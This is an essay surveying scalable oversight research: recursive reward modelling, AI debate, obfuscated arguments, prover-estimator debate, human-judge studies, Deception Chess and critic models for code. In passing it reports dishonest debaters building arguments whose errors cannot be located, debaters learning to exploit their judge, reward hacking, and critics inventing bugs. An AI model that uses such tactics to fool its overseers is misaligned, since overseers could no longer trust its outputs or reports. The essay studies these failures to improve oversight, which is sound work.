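*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) assumes that judging an outcome is often easier than producing it. A Go novice can't tell whether AlphaGo's move 37 was good, but can count the score at the end of the game. To give feedback on individual actions, people need to know roughly what the best behaviour is, so such feedback rarely produces agents that perform far better than people. If people judge only outcomes, the agent has to work out which actions led to them.

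Some outcomes are also too hard to judge. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels, where the evaluator would have to read a whole book for each rating. Recursive reward modelling deals with this in stages:

1. Developers train assistants on narrow tasks that people can judge unaided, such as summarising a plot or checking grammar.
2. The main agent writes a novel, and the assistants report on it.
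3. The evaluator rates the novel with the help of the reports, and a reward model learns from the ratings.
4. Developers repeat the process for harder tasks, using the agents they already have as assistants.

The reports have to cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the plot makes sense, the novelist can earn high ratings with an incoherent plot. Leike and colleagues suggest having another agent look for gaps in the list of checks.

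They leave open whether the assistants' mistakes accumulate. Suppose ten assistants each report on one aspect of a good but unusual novel, and each wrongly condemns it 5% of the time, independently of the others. An evaluator who rejects a novel after any bad report will reject this one 40% of the time. Requiring two bad reports lowers that to about 9%, but then a novel with one fatal flaw may pass.

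### Repairing programs piece by piece

Decomposition has helped people repair difficult programs. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 30 Python programmers repaired programs that GPT-4 had written for competition problems. Eleven were experts, including olympiad medallists. The study took 177 hours of the participants' time.

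The researchers' system split each program into functions, each with a short description of what it should do. To learn which splits helped, the researchers recorded people repairing programs and measured the share of tests that a program passed at each moment. Summing this share over the session gives a score that is higher when people get the program working sooner.

| | Original program | Decomposed program |
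|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, fully repaired | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts, fully repaired | 56.7% | 90.0% |

With decomposition, non-experts did slightly better than unaided experts, but decomposition helped little on problems that non-experts could fix in under 25 minutes. People correctly predicted which of two decompositions would help more only 49.5% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 62.5% of the time after seeing examples of earlier repairs.

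Wen and colleagues left out every problem that GPT-4 had solved on its first attempt. The experiment therefore shows that decomposition helps people fix wrong programs, but it doesn't test whether decomposition stops them from rejecting a strange program that works.

### Why a Go move is harder to split

A reviewer can test each function in a program separately because each has its own job, but a Go stone often has no value apart from the stones around it. Move 37 worked together with three earlier stones, at least two of which had also looked odd. Suppose each of four such stones would lose 2 points without the others, but together they gain 10. If four people judge one stone each, their answers add up to −8 instead of 10.

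Asking about combinations would fix this, but the number of questions grows quickly. Four stones have 15 combinations, counting single stones, and 20 stones have more than a million.

Splitting the judgement by what happens next also causes problems. Suppose Black plays a strange move. White has two good replies, and Black can follow each reply with a natural continuation or an unusual one. The table gives Black's final margin.

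| | Black continues naturally | Black continues unusually |
|---|---|---|
| White chooses reply A | −6.5 | +3.5 |
| White chooses reply B | −9.5 | +1.5 |

An evaluator who considers only natural continuations expects Black to lose. Someone who averages all four endings gets −2.75 and also rejects the move. But Black will choose the unusual continuation each time, so White does best with reply B and Black still wins by 1.5 points. The strange move is correct, although half of the endings are heavy defeats.

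A person who breaks this judgement into parts has to think to ask about the unusual continuations. If they could do that reliably, they might not have misjudged the move.

### Debate

In debate, a strong opponent chooses what to examine. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with these rules:

1. Two AI systems see a question and each gives an answer. The answers may be the same.
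2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things.
4. One side's gain is the other's loss, and training rewards each system for winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If both debaters choose their best points, the judge can decide from this one line of argument without fully comparing the two places.

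For Go, Irving and colleagues suggest having one copy of AlphaZero propose a move and another answer it. In the example above, the opponent picks reply B because reply A loses by more. The proposer answers with the unusual continuation, and the two copies play on until the game ends. The judge counts the stones and territory and finds that Black has won by 1.5 points. The judge never sees the other three endings and doesn't need to know why the strange move worked. If the move had been a blunder, a strong opponent would have shown a line in which Black loses.

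This could show that a move is correct even though it looks wrong, but only if both sides play well. Two copies of KataGo might both overlook the danger to a large ring of stones, and the final score would then make a blunder look correct. A later mistake could also make a good move look bad. Irving and colleagues note that amateurs can easily tell who won a game but struggle to say which moves were mistakes.

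Few problems come with a score like this, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) points out. Without one, the debaters have to find a fact that the judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large change to a program. The critic says that a function returns the wrong value. The change's author traces the calculation, the critic disputes one call to a software library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the installed version is different, so the judge only has to check the version number.

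### How far a short debate can reach

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes to show how a short debate can settle a very large question. There are 172 primes below 1,024. If a debater says there are 173, the opponent asks how many lie in each half of the range. At least one of the two counts must be wrong, so the opponent picks a half with a wrong count and asks again. After ten halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

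Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play and a judge of limited power, debate can answer any question in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who only checks a single proposed answer can handle the class NP, which computer scientists believe is smaller.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes on the final question. A human judge with a false belief about that question could choose the wrong side.

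### Is the truth easier to defend?

Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They tested it with an image classifier as the judge. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and took turns revealing pixels. The judge saw only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them and the dishonest one had to commit to one false answer at the start.

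The debaters couldn't lie to the classifier about the pixels. Human judges, unlike the classifier, may reject a true argument because they dislike its conclusion. Irving and colleagues worry that a debater could open with a false claim the judge already believes, and that no reply would change the judge's mind.

At the cliff, the honest debater could cite a measurement of how firm the ground is, and the misinformed evaluator might accept the argument if they trust the measurement. An argument about the chance of a fall would be harder to settle. Irving and colleagues note that a dishonest debater can choose the outcomes of random events so that each step looks plausible but the whole sequence almost never happens. One vivid simulated fall could then reinforce the evaluator's fear.

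*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some indirect support for the claim, but the study used subjective questions without known answers, and a debater's belief can be false.

### Arguments with an error nobody can find

A debate examines only one branch of an argument, so the honest side has to know which branch contains the error. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debates between people and found that the honest side often can't know this. A dishonest debater can build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument that both sides know is wrong without knowing where the error is.

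Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that isn't prime but is extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater divides the range of possible factors in two and claims that neither part contains one. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to spot this trick. They found it much harder to tell honest and dishonest arguments apart in their debates about physics problems.

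Correct arguments can also be long and fragile. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and fails if any one is wrong. If the judge thinks each step is 99% likely to be right, independently of the others, the judge should give the whole argument only about a 37% chance of being sound. In one of the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side. A judge who rejects such arguments will miss correct answers that need a long justification, while one who accepts them will also approve obfuscated arguments.

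Theorists have since designed debates that deal with this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a method that lets the honest side win with a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the full argument in a form that a person could judge. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

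Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 method, avoids writing everything out:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability.
3. The prover picks a probability that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that claim in the same way.

If neither side can find an error, the estimator wins. An obfuscated argument therefore fails, because the prover can't show that the estimator's doubts are misplaced.

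The method's guarantee that a correct argument can win holds only for stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusions aren't overturned by small changes in the probabilities. The 100-step argument is unstable, since lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37%. An argument that holds if any 60 of 100 pieces of evidence are true would hardly be affected by the same change. If every practical way of breaking down a true claim is unstable, the method rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these false rejections because their method can't distinguish unstable correct arguments from false ones.

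A Go move that works only if every later move is exactly right could be hard to defend this way. The results are also purely theoretical. The July 2026 version corrects an error that the definition of stability caused in the original main theorem.

### Experiments with human judges

The early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about long stories. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. The judges in these experiments lacked information that verified quotations could supply, but they didn't have to give up a strong belief.

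*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) covers a subject on which people did have strong beliefs. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19, judged whether factual claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o either argued both sides or acted as a single adviser for a side chosen at random. Each format had 448 sessions. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the numbers of sessions in which people changed their answers.

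| | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Correct after | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 45% | 46% |
| Correct answers abandoned | 15% | 31% |

Debate corrected no more wrong answers than the single adviser did, but people abandoned half as many correct answers with debate. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that people held with low confidence, but only 33% of those they held with high confidence.

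Some of the corrected answers must have been cases where people had first rejected a true claim, but these figures don't separate them from cases where people had first accepted a false one. They show that debate can correct mistaken judgements, but not whether it is better at helping people accept surprising truths or reject plausible falsehoods.

A larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing how people judge surprising truths. It collected 507 human decisions about unfamiliar science and technology. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. They then chose between two specific statements, one of which was true but conflicted with that belief. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to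 100 words each.

Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a conversation with a single adviser. Every wrong choice meant rejecting the true statement and accepting the false one, so debate must have led people to accept some true statements they had rejected.

The size of the benefit is less certain. The percentages correspond to 38 and 53 correct answers out of 92. The group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so even a debate that left everyone guessing would have raised its score. Guessing would produce at least 53 correct answers about 9% of the time.

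Combining judges' answers may help more than having the judges discuss them. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's answers and weighted each vote by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Answers given with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of all answers. A developer could train on only those answers.

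Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models gave mixed results. Carro and colleagues instructed several models to hold false beliefs. Debate, which included a case for the truth, raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1% to 8.1% and that of GPT-5.2 from 16.7% to 5.6%.

Debate may work differently in training, because debaters can learn what persuades a particular judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback, and another in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier tests in four games, including debate, in which oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

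### Weak chess players with conflicting advisers

Chess can directly test whether people recognise good advice that looks wrong, because a program can evaluate the moves afterwards. In *Deception Chess*, a weak player, advised by three stronger players, faced a computer. One adviser was honest, and the other two wanted him to lose. He knew this but didn't know which one was honest.

The player won, partly because the computer played badly and the liars gave good advice early on to gain his trust. But at move 30, the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simpler endgame that he thought was winning. The player found the idea suspicious and chose another move. At the end, the player was 70% sure that one of the liars was the honest adviser.

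The honest adviser later wondered whether he should have avoided suggestions that looked suspicious, even when he thought they were right. That would have been a form of overjustification, because he would have been giving worse advice to keep the player's trust.

One of the liars made the opposite mistake. At move 21, the honest adviser recommended a queen move, and the liar made up a worry that the queen might get trapped. The player chose a more passive move. Computer analysis later showed that the worry was justified and the passive move was best, so the liar had accidentally steered the player away from the honest adviser's bad advice.

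*AI debate*, a related exercise, asked readers to choose between two moves after reading a debate written by a chess player. The stronger move was to offer a queen exchange rather than make one immediately. All three readers who explained their choices picked the weaker move. One, a strong player, thought the better move looked "kind of artificial". Another preferred it at first, but lost trust when its defender gave a sequence of moves too long to check. But the two moves were close in strength, so the errors were small.

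In another position, a reader could question both advisers. He became 75% confident in the dishonest one and played a blunder. A program rated the honest adviser's move as worth about two pawns to White and the blunder as losing about two. He had asked many questions, but none about the reply that refuted the blunder.

These are a handful of decisions by volunteers, with people playing the AI advisers, so we can't estimate an error rate from them. A larger experiment by Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021), *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, also found that an adviser who lied strategically won more influence over people than an honest one. Lying helped when people were ignoring the adviser. People may ignore an honest adviser from the start if the adviser's answer is surprising.

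### Critic models for code

A critic model looks for errors in another model's work and describes them to a human reviewer. This is like a debate in which only one side speaks. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained such models at OpenAI using RLHF. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also found more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

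The errors in the "flawless" data were false approvals, so critics can catch some mistakes that people have missed. The other two results compare critiques and the number of bugs found, not reviewers' decisions to accept or reject code. None of the three results shows whether critics help people accept code that is correct but unusual. Critics can also cause false rejections, because they sometimes invent bugs. McAleese and colleagues found that people working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but reported fewer invented ones.

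Making a critic report more problems can easily cause too many sound programs to be rejected. Suppose 20 of 100 programs contain bugs, and a reviewer rejects every program the critic flags and approves the rest. A cautious critic flags 12 of the buggy programs and four sound ones. A less cautious critic flags 17 buggy programs and 24 sound ones. Switching to the second critic reduces false approvals from eight to three but raises false rejections from four to 24. If unusual code attracts more false reports, correct but unfamiliar solutions will be wrongly rejected most often.

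Reviewers can often check a complaint about code if the critic has to supply an input that makes the program fail. They can run the program on that input and dismiss the complaint if nothing goes wrong. This requirement would protect unusual programs that work, but the critic couldn't report bugs that it suspects but can't demonstrate. Complaints about whether code is easy to maintain can't be checked this way.

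*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's internal code, and that over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. Those reactions measure whether developers like the comments, not how many sound changes the model wrongly criticises. The paper also warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much.

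The reviewer did much better when it could see the whole code base instead of only the changed lines. A change that looks wrong by itself may be right because of code elsewhere, just as the value of a Go stone may depend on others across the board.
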